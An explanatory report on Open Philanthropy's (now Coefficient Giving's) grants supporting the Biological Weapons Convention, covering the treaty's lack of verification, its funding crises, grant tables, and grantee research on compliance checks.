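# Open Philanthropy's grants for the Biological Weapons Convention and against the spread of biological weapons

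## What the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, and who pays for work on it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the 1972 treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. From 2017, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded work to strengthen the treaty and keep states from building such weapons. It paid for retreats for diplomats, research on how outsiders might check whether a state is complying, and think tanks concerned with state weapons programmes. Grants for the treaty were a small part of the funder's biosecurity spending, which totaled about $191 million by February 2024. The treaty's own finances are even smaller. In 2017, its member states budgeted about $1.1 million for the whole convention.

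### What the treaty bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but left states free to develop and stockpile them, and several states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The BWC, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. 189 states have joined it, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025), a background paper from its secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit. Four more have signed without ratifying, and another four, including Israel, have done neither.

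Article I bans states parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. Other articles require them to destroy any they have, not to help anyone else obtain them, and to take whatever measures are needed to implement the ban at home. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Article X gives members a right to share in the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and they spend much of their negotiating time in Geneva arguing over how to carry it out.

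Article I bans any biological agent or toxin whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with the means of delivering it. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. The treaty uses it instead of a list of forbidden organisms because of dual use. The same knowledge and equipment can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons programme, so a ban on the materials themselves would shut down a good deal of medicine. Judging by purpose also lets the treaty cover agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. The convention has no inspectors, but if it did, they would have to establish what a laboratory was for as well as what was in it. This would be difficult for defensive research, because a state studying a threat in order to protect itself may do much the same work as a state preparing an attack.

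### Decisions by consensus

The states parties decide by consensus. A text passes only when no delegation objects, so one government can hold up all the others. The rule has a rationale, since few states would let a majority vote settle a matter of national security, and a text that every state accepted is harder for any of them to disown later.

The treaty's annual meeting in December 2025 was supposed to last three days but closed on the first. Richard Guthrie, whose daily reports have followed the treaty's meetings since 2006, described it in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the two previous years, over how observers might take part. The chair paused the meeting for twenty minutes of consultations, which lasted ninety, and the states then took only formal decisions. A dozen or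 so delegations spoke, and none openly backed Russia. Because of the dispute over observers, Guthrie noted in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), the states had not properly discussed the treaty's budget or the secretariat's annual report since 2022.

The BWC's official record, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), lists 119 delegations and records no consensus on the programme of work or the rules of procedure. It does not name the objector, so the evidence for who objected comes from Guthrie.

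### No inspectors, no science body, a very small office

In a video message to diplomats in Geneva on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the treaty has no permanent body to assess developments in science and technology, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and no way to verify compliance, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He was addressing the Working Group, a body of states parties. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, the group was trying that week to agree on recommendations for the treaty's next Review Conference in 2027.

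The BWC has no verification system, meaning agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for judging whether a state keeps the treaty. As a transparency measure, the states agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports, which now cover subjects such as laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 states had submitted that year's report, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected the total to pass the record of 113. No inspector follows up on the reports, and many are available only to other states.

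The complaint procedures are not much stronger. States have held two formal consultative meetings under Article V, one in 1997 at Cuba's request and one in 2022 at Russia's, and neither ended in an agreed finding. States can also complain to the Security Council, but any of its five permanent members can veto action on the complaint.

This weakness has mattered in practice. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries (official custodians), greatly expanded a secret weapons programme at about the time it signed. At its height, the programme employed up to 65,000 people. Western governments learned a good deal about it from defectors, but no treaty procedure brought it to light.

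The member states also review new scientific developments infrequently, at Review Conferences held about every five years, and no standing group of scientists advises them in between.

The Implementation Support Unit, a UN office in Geneva that the states created in 2006, handles the convention's day-to-day work. It had three staff until the 2022 Review Conference approved a fourth. The record of the December 2025 meeting lists five officers and an intern; voluntary funding may account for the fifth officer. At the Working Group's session the week before, according to CBW Events, an intern typed the delegates' amendments into the live draft on the screen.

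The BWC is usually compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which also defines weapons by their purpose but has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 employees. In its budget decision for 2026, the OPCW (2025) set spending at €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and approved 210 inspections of industrial sites. The BWC's $1.1 million is a 2017 figure, and its secretariat has grown a little since. Even if the BWC's cost has doubled, the OPCW spends more than thirty times as much. Verification accounts for only part of the gap, since the OPCW's budget would still be almost €50 million without it.

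In December 2024 the United States suggested that a lean organisation for the BWC might run on about half the OPCW's budget, as Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024). That would be around €41 million a year.

The treaty has had some effect. In CBW Events (2026), Guthrie pointed out that biological weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators had feared, and he gave the BWC a major part of the credit. The weapons' limited spread is a matter of record, but the treaty's role in it is harder to test, because states may have had their own military or moral reasons for avoiding such weapons.

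### How verification failed before

States have made one long attempt to add verification to the convention. It began in 1991, when the Third Review Conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint only. In four sessions over 1992 and 1993, the experts drew up 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, collecting declarations or watching by satellite. Others required visiting a facility to interview staff, audit records or take samples.

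The experts assessed each measure, alone and in combination. They considered how much information it would provide and how much it would miss, whether it could distinguish prohibited work from permitted work, what money, staff and equipment it would need, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets. They reported in September 1993 that some of the measures would strengthen the treaty and could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence that states were complying. They did not say the measures could prove compliance, but their findings were enough for the states to continue.

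A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group met 24 times between 1995 and 2001. Its draft would have set up an international organisation whose inspectors would regularly visit declared biological facilities and could investigate suspicious ones. The delegations never agreed on how extensive the visits should be or on export controls. In March 2001 the chairman tried to break the deadlock by circulating his own 210-page compromise text.

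That July, the George W. Bush administration rejected both the protocol's text and the whole approach behind it. American officials argued that the protocol would not have improved compliance and would have harmed national security and commercial interests. Many analysts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, disagreed and thought the decision undercut the government's own warnings about biological weapons in Iraq and elsewhere.

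After the American refusal, several delegations wanted to continue the talks without the United States, but the need for consensus stopped them, according to CBW Events. It is unclear how much a protocol would have been worth without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. At the Fifth Review Conference, late in 2001, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference broke off for a year. When it resumed, the states agreed only to annual meetings that could discuss issues but not make decisions. In 2006 they added the three-person secretariat, a modest substitute for the organisation in the draft protocol.

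### The cash crisis of 2017

Even this small operation nearly ran out of money. On 21 March 2017 the ambassadors of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the convention's three depositaries, wrote jointly to the other states parties. They warned that the remaining funds would cover the secretariat's contracts only until the end of April, and that the annual meeting in December was also at risk.

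The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders went through the treaty's accounts in Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017). On 28 February the treaty had a deficit of $379,557 against a budget of $1,109,500 for the year. Brazil owed 78.6 per cent of the deficit and had paid late, in part or not at all in every year since 2001 except 2011. Most of the other debts were trivial, with 107 states owing less than $1,000 each and 51 of those owing less than $100.

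Sums like these would not trouble most organisations, but they threatened the BWC because of how the UN handles its money. New financial rules required the UN to have cash in the bank before it could renew a contract or convene a meeting. A new accounting system also made it very hard to move money between budget lines, so money for salaries could run out while money for interpreters sat unused. The BWC had no reserve, and its secretariat could not borrow from central UN funds because it sits inside a UN office but is not a core UN unit.

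Zanders reported in The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* that the deficit had fallen to $188,631 by 31 March and that the UN had extended the staff contracts to the end of the year. Brazil's debt had not changed. Campaigners from several disarmament groups began writing to the states that owed the most. In 2018 the states cut their annual meeting short for lack of funds, and at that meeting they set up a working capital fund to cover gaps left by late payments. CBW Events judged that the fund had eased the problem but not solved it, and delegates in December 2024 were still urging one another to pay on time and in full.

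Some people looked outside governments for help. In April 2017 Koblentz warned, in *Can Bill Gates rescue the Bioweapons Convention?* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the crisis seriously endangered the world's only forum where governments, scientists and the private sector could plan together against bioweapons. The campaigners instead wanted the member states to pay what they owed. That position had some merit, because the debts were small enough for any of these governments to settle, and a donor who covered them would have relieved the pressure to do so.

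### Open Philanthropy and the other funders

By then, the private funder Open Philanthropy had been working on biosecurity for about two years. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has remained its main source of money. Open Philanthropy's records describe grants as "recommended" because its staff investigate a proposal and recommend it, and Good Ventures or another donor then pays. The biosecurity programme dates from about 2015 and concentrates on global catastrophic biological risks, meaning events severe enough to cause sudden, widespread disaster beyond what governments can control. In November 2025, as it took on more donors besides Good Ventures, the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

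Governments pay for most of the practical work on the treaty. Besides their compulsory dues, some give voluntarily through the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). UNODA's list of voluntary donors names 18 states, including the United States, Japan, India and Kazakhstan, and two international partners, but no private foundations. One partner, the European Union, has given the larger published sum, over €14 million since 2006, or very roughly €700,000 a year. Most of it is for training and similar help in developing countries. The other partner, the Global Partnership, is a group of governments that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It is paying for a four-year project to help African states join the treaty and write it into national law.

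Foundations were spending about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, broadly defined, according to a rough estimate from about the start of 2024 that Open Philanthropy commissioned. The Wellcome Trust accounted for about $370 million, the Gates Foundation for $330 million, the vaccine coalition CEPI for $180 million and the Novo Nordisk Foundation for $110 million. Those four make up nearly the whole total, yet the same estimate ranked Open Philanthropy somewhere between fourth and eighth, so the figures are imprecise. The estimate took at most 40 hours, and its author thought it could be off by a factor of two or three.

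Most of the money goes to disease surveillance, vaccines and research on how infections work. Only about 4 per cent goes to the catastrophic risks that concern Open Philanthropy. The author guessed, without much confidence, that Open Philanthropy and like-minded donors supply more than four-fifths of all philanthropic money for those risks. If that is roughly right, an organisation seeking private money for work on biological weapons had few other donors to ask.

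## The grants: amounts, reasons and the funder's later priorities

From 2017 to 2024, Open Philanthropy spent about $813,000 on work specific to the BWC or to the underlying norm against biological weapons. In the same years it gave about $37 million to two American organisations that work on biological weapons among other things, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Council on Strategic Risks. Any estimate of the funder's total spending against biological weapons depends mostly on how much of that $37 million went to such work, and the public grant records have no breakdown.

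### Grants for the treaty and its norm

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterAcademy Partnership | November 2017 | $14,605 | Side event at the treaty's December 2017 meeting |
| Biosecure Ltd | December 2018 | $25,000 | Research on ways to strengthen the norm against biological weapons |
| Federation of American Scientists | 2020 | $175,000 | Study of the merits of a science advisory body for the treaty |
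| iGEM Foundation | November 2021 | $300,000 | Two-year project on verification |
| Biosecure Ltd | July 2022 | $155,714 | Workshop on verification |
| Wilton Park | September 2022 | $47,722 | Retreat for officials and diplomats before the Ninth Review Conference |
| Early-career delegation | October 2022 | $48,032 | Travel to the Ninth Review Conference |
| Wilton Park | August 2024 | $43,484 | Event for officials and diplomats before a Working Group meeting |
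| Ryan Teo | Undated | $3,600 | Open-access fee for a paper on verification |
| **Total** | | **$813,157** | |

Work on verification received 56 per cent of this money. The largest grant went to iGEM, a foundation that runs a student competition in synthetic biology. Open Philanthropy called verification "chronically neglected", one of the few reasons it gave on these short pages. Another 22 per cent went to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, to study Open Philanthropy's question of whether the treaty should have its own scientific advisers. Guterres later told diplomats that the treaty lacked three things, including verification and scientific advice.

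About 19 per cent of the money paid to bring people to the treaty's meetings or prepare them for one. Two of these grants went to Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts private discussions among officials.

None of the nine grants went to the treaty's secretariat or its budget. Together they come to less than the treaty's 2017 budget, and to about 0.4 per cent of what Open Philanthropy had spent on biosecurity by February 2024.

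Two of the figures are doubtful. Open Philanthropy lists the travel grants at $48,032 in total, but Good Ventures' *Travel Grants for the Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference (2022)* has that sum at the top of the page and $44,032 in the text. Open Philanthropy converted the first Wilton Park grant, of 53,700 Swiss francs, to $47,722, which looks too low because a franc was worth slightly more than a dollar in September 2022. Correcting either figure would change the overall total by less than 1 per cent.

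The total may also be missing whole projects. Open Philanthropy publishes almost all its grants but withholds some for safety, for privacy, or because publicity could help a grantee's political opponents, according to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*. It doesn't usually publish contracts either, though it did publish its $25,000 contract with the consultancy Biosecure in 2018, in *Biosecure Ltd — Campaign Against Bioweapons Research*. Grantees might also want to keep private diplomacy about weapons programmes quiet, so $813,000 is a minimum.

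### Broader support for two organisations

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI | October 2017 | $6,000,000 | Biosecurity programme, three years |
| NTI | November 2018 | $1,904,942 | Projects on catastrophic biological risks, including strengthening the BWC, three years |
| NTI | February 2020 | $8,000,000 | Biosecurity programme, three years |
| NTI | December 2021 | $1,250,000 | Work on catastrophic biological risks, two years |
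| NTI | 2023 | $7,831,500 | Gene synthesis safeguards, the regime against biological weapons and building the field, three years |
| Council on Strategic Risks | March 2020 | $410,000 | Fellows, research and workshops on preventing biological weapons |
| Council on Strategic Risks | November 2020 | $2,050,000 | The same, plus a new policy programme, two years |
| Council on Strategic Risks | September 2022 | $2,898,350 | Biosecurity fellowships and policy, two years |
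| Council on Strategic Risks | May 2023 | $326,500 | Biosecurity fellowships |
| Council on Strategic Risks | 2024 | $141,222 | Biosecurity fellowship |
| Council on Strategic Risks | 2024 | $6,530,000 | Biosecurity fellowships, policy and general operations, three years |

The five NTI grants in the table add up to $24,986,442, and the six on Open Philanthropy's list for the Council on Strategic Risks add up to $12,356,072. NTI received more than its total here because the table leaves out a $500,000 grant for work on COVID-19, which is described separately in Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support (May 2020)*. The table also leaves out a July 2018 grant that Open Philanthropy mentions in its note on the November 2018 one.

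Open Philanthropy changed some amounts after awarding the grants. Good Ventures' page *Council on Strategic Risks — Biological Weapons Prevention (November 2020)* lists $2,050,000 at the top and $780,000 in the text, while a summary on Open Philanthropy's site lists $880,000 for the same grant. Open Philanthropy seems to have increased the grant in steps, the last in January 2023, and gave no reason. It also revised NTI's 2020 grant twice.

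Outsiders cannot tell how much of this money went to work on biological weapons. Most of it is general support or close to it, so the recipient decides how to divide it among its projects. Even where Open Philanthropy listed aims, it gave a single sum for all of them. Its 2023 grant of $7.8 million had three aims: safeguards on gene synthesis (making DNA to order), a stronger regime against biological weapons, and building the field. There is no evidence of how the money was divided among them.

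The Council's early grants are closer to the subject. Open Philanthropy made the first in March 2020 for work "aimed at preventing the development of biological weapons", and the second grant's description was nearly the same. The two grants total $2.46 million. But they paid for fellowships, workshops and policy research, and a fellow trained with that money might never work on the treaty. By September 2022 Open Philanthropy was describing its funding more loosely, as support for biosecurity fellowships and policy.

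Open Philanthropy therefore spent between $0.8 million, counting only the treaty grants, and $38 million, counting every dollar to NTI and the Council as well. The smaller figure probably understates even the spending on the treaty, because the two organisations would have matched the first table's total by spending just 2.2 per cent of their grants on treaty work.

### The reasons for backing NTI

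*Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*, Open Philanthropy's page on its $6 million grant of October 2017, gives the fullest explanation for any of these grants. NTI is a Washington nonprofit that former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded in 2001 to reduce the risks from weapons of mass destruction. Its biosecurity programme had a new head, Elizabeth Cameron, who had previously run global health security and biodefence at the White House National Security Council.

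Open Philanthropy justified the grant largely by its view of NTI and of Cameron. It credited NTI with past successes in nuclear security and arms control and with an unusual ability to work with foreign governments on hard security problems. It also expected NTI to take some interest in catastrophic risks, though less than Open Philanthropy's own staff did, and predicted only a "moderate level of engagement" with those risks during the grant.

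About $2.1 million of the budget was for staff time, $2.65 million for the direct costs of projects and $500,000 for overhead. The remaining $750,000 was for ideas NTI had not yet developed. The planned projects included biosecurity work in China, international norms for dual-use research and new approaches to disease surveillance. Work on the BWC was not among them, so NTI's later work on the treaty is not a reason to count this grant as treaty funding.

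The funder's main reservation was that hiring or projects might run late, because NTI had ambitious plans and needed to hire people to carry them out. Open Philanthropy published no targets for judging the grant afterwards. It also did not publicly discuss the possibility that NTI might deliver everything on time and still change little, though it may have done so in private. Its communications staff draft the public pages, and grantees often see them before publication, as NTI did here, which makes frank criticism less likely.

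Open Philanthropy also thought that NTI was unlikely to find much general support elsewhere for its biosecurity programme. NTI announced the $6 million together with $250,000 from the Gates Foundation, so Open Philanthropy supplied 96 per cent of the new money in that announcement. The programme would probably have grown much more slowly without Open Philanthropy's grant, though it is harder to say whether another group would have done similar work.

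Jaime Yassif, then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for biosecurity, investigated the grant. She met Cameron and another NTI executive several times and commented on the budget and project plans. In 2018 she joined NTI. Her former colleague Claire Zabel investigated the November 2018 grant to NTI, the first in the table with the BWC among its stated purposes. Such moves are common in a field with few specialists and even fewer funders, and using another investigator was a sensible precaution. But because Yassif joined NTI so soon after making the original case for funding it, her 2017 assessment provides little independent evidence of how well the money was spent.

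Open Philanthropy published only a sentence or two about most of the small grants. It described the 2017 side event, planned by the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, as part of a "general effort to strengthen the BWC". This suggests that the early grants were part of a plan, although the funder's notes on them don't set one out. The travel grants were meant to recruit people for the field as well as support the treaty, since *Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference Travel Grants* invited applications from people early in their careers whose chief interest was in catastrophic biological risks.

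### Renewals

Funders usually stop supporting grantees they are unhappy with, so renewals are some evidence that Open Philanthropy was satisfied. The Council on Strategic Risks did very well by this measure, with its support rising from $410,000 in the first grant to about $1.4 million a year under the 2022 grant and $2.2 million a year under the largest 2024 grant. That 2024 grant also covered general operations, which a funder is unlikely to pay for unless it trusts the management. Support for NTI was steadier, at roughly $2 million to $3.3 million a year across the grants in the table, with no clear upward trend.

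These renewals are evidence about the organisations more than about the treaty. Open Philanthropy could have renewed the Council's money because its fellows went on to good jobs, or NTI's because of its work on DNA synthesis. The second Wilton Park grant is better evidence, since Open Philanthropy was paying for the same kind of gathering again and presumably someone there thought the first had been worthwhile. But the second cost only £33,000, and a funder of this size might repeat such a cheap event without examining its results closely.

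### Treaty strengthening in the 2022 project list

In January 2022 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had investigated several of these grants for Open Philanthropy, published *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* with Ethan Alley. The list included treaty strengthening as one of six areas of work, alongside early detection, protective equipment, medical countermeasures, sterilisation and refuges.

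Their suggestions for the treaty mostly bypassed the negotiations in Geneva. The first was to offer prizes to whistleblowers, which would suit a treaty whose worst known violation came to light largely through defectors. The second was bilateral agreements, which would need the consent of two governments instead of all 189 parties. The third was a team that would search scientific publications, job advertisements and equipment supply chains for signs of illicit work. It could start without any treaty negotiation and would do a little of what inspectors do, though it could not enter a laboratory or determine the purpose of the work inside.

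Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that most of the projects on their list could reduce catastrophic biological risk by more than "1% or so" in relative terms. If the chance of a biological catastrophe in the next century were 1 per cent, the figure they used as an illustration, a relative cut of 1 per cent would lower it to 0.99 per cent. That is an absolute reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000.

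If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, even a one-in-10,000 reduction in its probability would save 80,000 lives on average. This estimate is proportional to the starting risk, so if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1 per cent, the same relative cut would save 8,000 lives.

It is also unclear whether the estimate covers the treaty. "Most" of six areas could mean four, and Snyder-Beattie and Alley did not say which ones fell short, although a footnote applies the arithmetic to each area. They added that their confidence varied widely and that they had not investigated the details thoroughly. They gave rough costs for some projects, such as under $50 million a year for an early detection centre, but none for the treaty ideas, so nobody can work out whether treaty work was better value than the others.

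The funder made at least four more grants in support of the treaty after the list came out, totalling about $295,000. They paid for a verification workshop, two diplomatic gatherings and the travel programme. None had a whistleblower prize, a bilateral agreement or an open-source monitoring team as its stated purpose.

### The treaty's absence from the 2026 priorities

By 2026 the treaty had dropped out of the funder's public priorities. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May of that year, did not mention the BWC. It invited applications in four areas: equipment and technology to stop infections spreading, such as stockpiled masks and air filters; safeguards on risky technologies; policy and advocacy; and building the field. Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, over a hundred times what it had spent on the treaty grants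 in seven years.

It did mention open-source intelligence, the monitoring idea from 2022, but placed it outside the core priorities, among areas where it was "much less likely to fund proposals". In 2026, a member of its biosecurity staff published a list of ten urgent projects, which also omits the treaty. Open Philanthropy's list of recent biosecurity grants, as of November 2025, has eleven entries after the second Wilton Park event, worth $28.6 million in total, and none has the treaty in its title.

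One could infer that the funder had judged the treaty work a failure. The states parties had made little visible progress, and the 2026 call especially encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by a "concrete real-world outcome", which negotiations rarely produce when any government can block a decision.

A place outside Coefficient Giving's core priorities does not necessarily mean that the funder thinks a programme failed. Its secondary list includes detection by genetic sequencing, for which it had recently given the nonprofit SecureBio $3.4 million, and germicidal ultraviolet light, for which it had recently funded a study at the University of Pretoria. Early detection was the first item on the 2022 list. Nothing suggests that the funder considers these programmes failures.

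New risks account for part of the change. Coefficient Giving wrote that some of the greatest dangers may come from viruses engineered with AI tools or from mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. It was still willing to fund diplomacy on these subjects and suggested international dialogues on mirror life as a possible project. But it also named states among those who might acquire powerful biological weapons, so the problem the treaty addresses remained, and AI could well make a state programme more dangerous.

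Another possibility is that existing grantees were already doing this work. The staff member who listed the ten projects said that some others did not need to be included because people were already working on them. NTI and the Council both had three-year grants that could have been running when the call opened. This explanation is plausible for policy research on state weapons programmes but less convincing for the treaty-specific work, since iGEM's two-year verification grant dated from 2021 and the Wilton Park grants each paid for a single event.

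The best-supported explanation is that the funder preferred physical defences. Snyder-Beattie and Alley had already argued in 2022 that a government can stockpile protective equipment before it knows what the threat is, and that an attacker cannot easily engineer a way around a physical barrier. Masks also work even if a hostile state breaks its promises. Four of the ten projects on the 2026 staff list are physical defences, such as stockpiled respirators and home-made cleanrooms. The list's author thought that most preventive measures were more likely than stockpiles to fall short, but would be extremely valuable if they succeeded. This pessimism about prevention in general may have counted against treaty work. But a funder could expect the next dollar to do more good elsewhere and still believe that its earlier treaty grants had been well worth their small cost.

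The funder appears never to have published an evaluation of the treaty grants or of the larger ones to NTI and the Council, though doing so could settle the matter. NTI's last three-year grant in the table dates from 2023, so it runs out in about 2026. Whether Coefficient Giving renews it, and whether it still lists the regime against biological weapons among the grant's purposes, would be better evidence of its view than the wording of a call for new proposals.

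## What the funded research and think tanks produced

Much of the grantees' published work deals with the practical problem of how outsiders could tell whether a laboratory is breaking the treaty. Some grantees proposed ways to check, while others looked for ways to discourage states from pursuing biological weapons without having to catch violators.

### Why verification is hard

Inspectors under the chemical and nuclear treaties rely heavily on accounting. They document a country's facilities, equipment and raw materials and compare the results with what it has declared. *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Cropper, Rath and colleagues, 2023) argued that accounting alone cannot work for biology.

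Verification is difficult partly because microbes reproduce, so a state can keep a weapons option open with only a small stock. An inspector therefore learns very little from finding every declared vial in its place.

Dual use is a deeper difficulty. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a report for NTI, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) noted that biotechnology is used throughout the economy and is more dual use than the technologies covered by other arms control treaties. They distinguished a state's capacity (its buildings, equipment, staff and money) from its capability (its knowledge and skill) and its intent. Capacity is the easiest of the three for outsiders to see, but it proves little about intent. Fort Detrick in Maryland, which once housed American weapons research, has expanded greatly since then, yet its work is now peaceful.

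Companies have their own reasons for keeping inspectors out. A firm's strains and production methods may be its most valuable property, and an inspector who takes samples and reads notebooks could discover them. When the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, its officials objected that it would put "confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

Intent is even harder to verify because no instrument measures it, so inspectors have to infer it, for example from a mismatch between a laboratory's stated research and its purchases. Governments have yet to decide what they would want inspectors to establish. Many were still in the "early stages of conceptual thinking" about verification in December 2023, according to UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute.

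### The arithmetic of rare violations

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that five of 5,000 laboratories are violating the treaty, and that a check on purchasing records catches 80 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The check would flag four violators and about 100 innocent laboratories, so only about one flag in 26 would be correct.

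Now add a second check with the same error rates, and suppose that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The results depend on whether a laboratory must fail both checks or only one:

| Rule for flagging a laboratory | Violators flagged, out of 5 | Innocent laboratories flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Both checks must flag it | 3.2 | 2 | 62% |
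| Either check is enough | 4.8 | 198 | 2% |

The figures are averages, so they include fractions of a laboratory. Requiring both checks to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but it misses 1.8 violators instead of one.

The improvement depends on the checks being independent, and in practice they may not be. A large vaccine plant buys a lot of growth medium and uses a lot of electricity, so checks on purchases and on power use could both flag it just because it is large. If the second check also flagged half of the 100 innocent laboratories that the first had flagged, 50 false alarms would remain and only 6 per cent of the flags would be correct.

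How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. An organisation like the chemical weapons inspectorate, which plans about 200 industrial inspections a year, could manage a hundred quiet follow-up visits. The BWC has no inspectors to make such visits, and making a hundred public accusations instead would be far more damaging.

### The iGEM project and the Biosecure workshop

Open Philanthropy's verification grant to iGEM was for a project led by Piers Millett. Six months after the award, *Feasibility of On-Site Verification* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) assessed whether science had made verification more feasible since governments last studied the question in 1993. The abstract lists no funder, but the grant very likely supported the paper, given its subject, its date and Millett's role.

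Millett and his colleagues concentrated on what inspectors could do inside a facility but also considered methods that work from a distance. They applied criteria that the states parties had developed for the earlier talks. They concluded that it "might be feasible to identify non-compliance" by combining many measures and sources of information, including signs of unusual behaviour.

This is the logic of the second check, and it has the same weakness. A firmer answer than "might" would require knowing how often each measure errs and whether the measures err together. Trials at real laboratories could provide some of that information, but they could not show whether governments would let inspectors in. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, also saw promise in newer forensic and open-source methods but noted a gap between what is technically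 possible and how the member states view it.

Cropper and colleagues cited the paper as a counterweight to experts who consider verification impossible at present. But Open Philanthropy also helped to publish their article, so one grantee was citing another.

Biosecure's 2022 workshop was meant to explore ways to verify compliance, according to Open Philanthropy. No report of it seems to be public. Officials often speak more freely in closed meetings, and participants may have taken ideas from this one into the negotiations. But the workshop's grant was the third-largest of the treaty grants, and outsiders have no way to judge what it achieved.

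### A menu of small steps

Open Philanthropy spent the least on the most detailed proposal it supported. Nicholas Cropper, Shrestha Rath and Ryan Teo wrote the first version, *Creating a Verification Protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), for a competition that NTI sponsors for newcomers to biosecurity. *Health Security* published a later version in September 2023, with Kelsey Lane Warmbrod and Mary Lancaster, two experts whom the three had interviewed for the first version, as co-authors. Open Philanthropy did not fund the research, but it paid the fee that made the journal version free to read.

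The proposal has three modules, each of which could work without the others:

- **A stronger secretariat.** A rotating group of experts, overseen by the UN Secretary-General's office, would support the Implementation Support Unit. Its first job would be to read the annual reports that states submit, compare them with public information and raise any inconsistencies with the states.
- **Annual reports from every state.** The reports would become mandatory one form at a time. The form on national laws and regulations would come first, because it shows how much effort a well-resourced state is putting into carrying out the treaty. Richer states would have to share money and expertise with those that struggle to report, and text-analysis software would reduce the work.
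- **A filter for accusations.** Before a formal consultative meeting under Article V, a neutral chairperson or a rotating group of states would review the complaint. With advice from experts, the reviewer could dismiss it or send it on for all the states to consider. This would make it harder to use the procedure for political theatre.

Cropper and colleagues set no order for adopting the modules, which they called a "menu" in the 2022 version. States would start with a modest form of whichever module they could agree on, expand it as they gained confidence, and switch to another if they got stuck. Money is the exception, since the authors think any kind of verification would need a larger and steadier budget.

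The modules are all based on the assumption that if reporting becomes easy and poor states get help with it, a state that still refuses to cooperate probably has something to hide. The 2022 version went further and redefined verification as a collective judgment of whether a state intends to comply.

That inference is shaky. Dozens of states still submit no annual report. Help and better software would reduce that number, but some governments would still not report, out of indifference or to protect industrial secrets. Violators are rare, so most of the states that still didn't report would probably be innocent, and a careful violator could submit every form on time.

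Some states oppose any gradual reform, arguing that small successes would reduce the pressure for a legally binding agreement, which they see as the only lasting solution. Cropper and colleagues replied that minor victories could build the goodwill needed for harder questions, and that waiting for a perfect opportunity is worse. Both effects are possible, and the record since 2001 does not show which occurred. States made some small reforms, such as creating the secretariat in 2006, and still have no binding agreement, but they might also have none if they had not made those reforms.

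The need for consensus is a harder problem for a plan that its authors present as politically feasible. Each item on the menu needs the agreement of all the states parties, and mandatory reports would be a new obligation of the kind they have long resisted. Offering a choice helps when governments dislike different reforms, but it does not help much if one government is willing to block them all.

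The proposal gave Teo a hearing in Geneva. UNIDIR (2023) thanked him in its introductory guide to verification as one of three panellists whose discussion had informed the text. This is evidence that he had access, but not that any government has taken up the plan.

### The science advisers and the campaign study

Open Philanthropy funded a Federation of American Scientists study of a possible science advisory body, and this study had a much clearer route into the negotiations. In March 2021 the Federation began a series of workshops with 40 senior scientists, diplomats and academics (InterAcademy Partnership, 2021). The participants agreed that the advice should be independent, strictly technical and free of politics. They disagreed about how large the body should be, who should sit on it and what qualifications its members should have.

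The findings became an official working paper at the treaty's expert meeting that summer. The American representative introduced it on the first day, and Jenifer Mackby of the Federation presented it. The paper reported "broad support" among the states for a more structured advisory process, and several delegations and the chair of the session responded warmly, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2021). The InterAcademy Partnership helped to host the workshops, so it is not a neutral source, but the official presentation is a matter of record.

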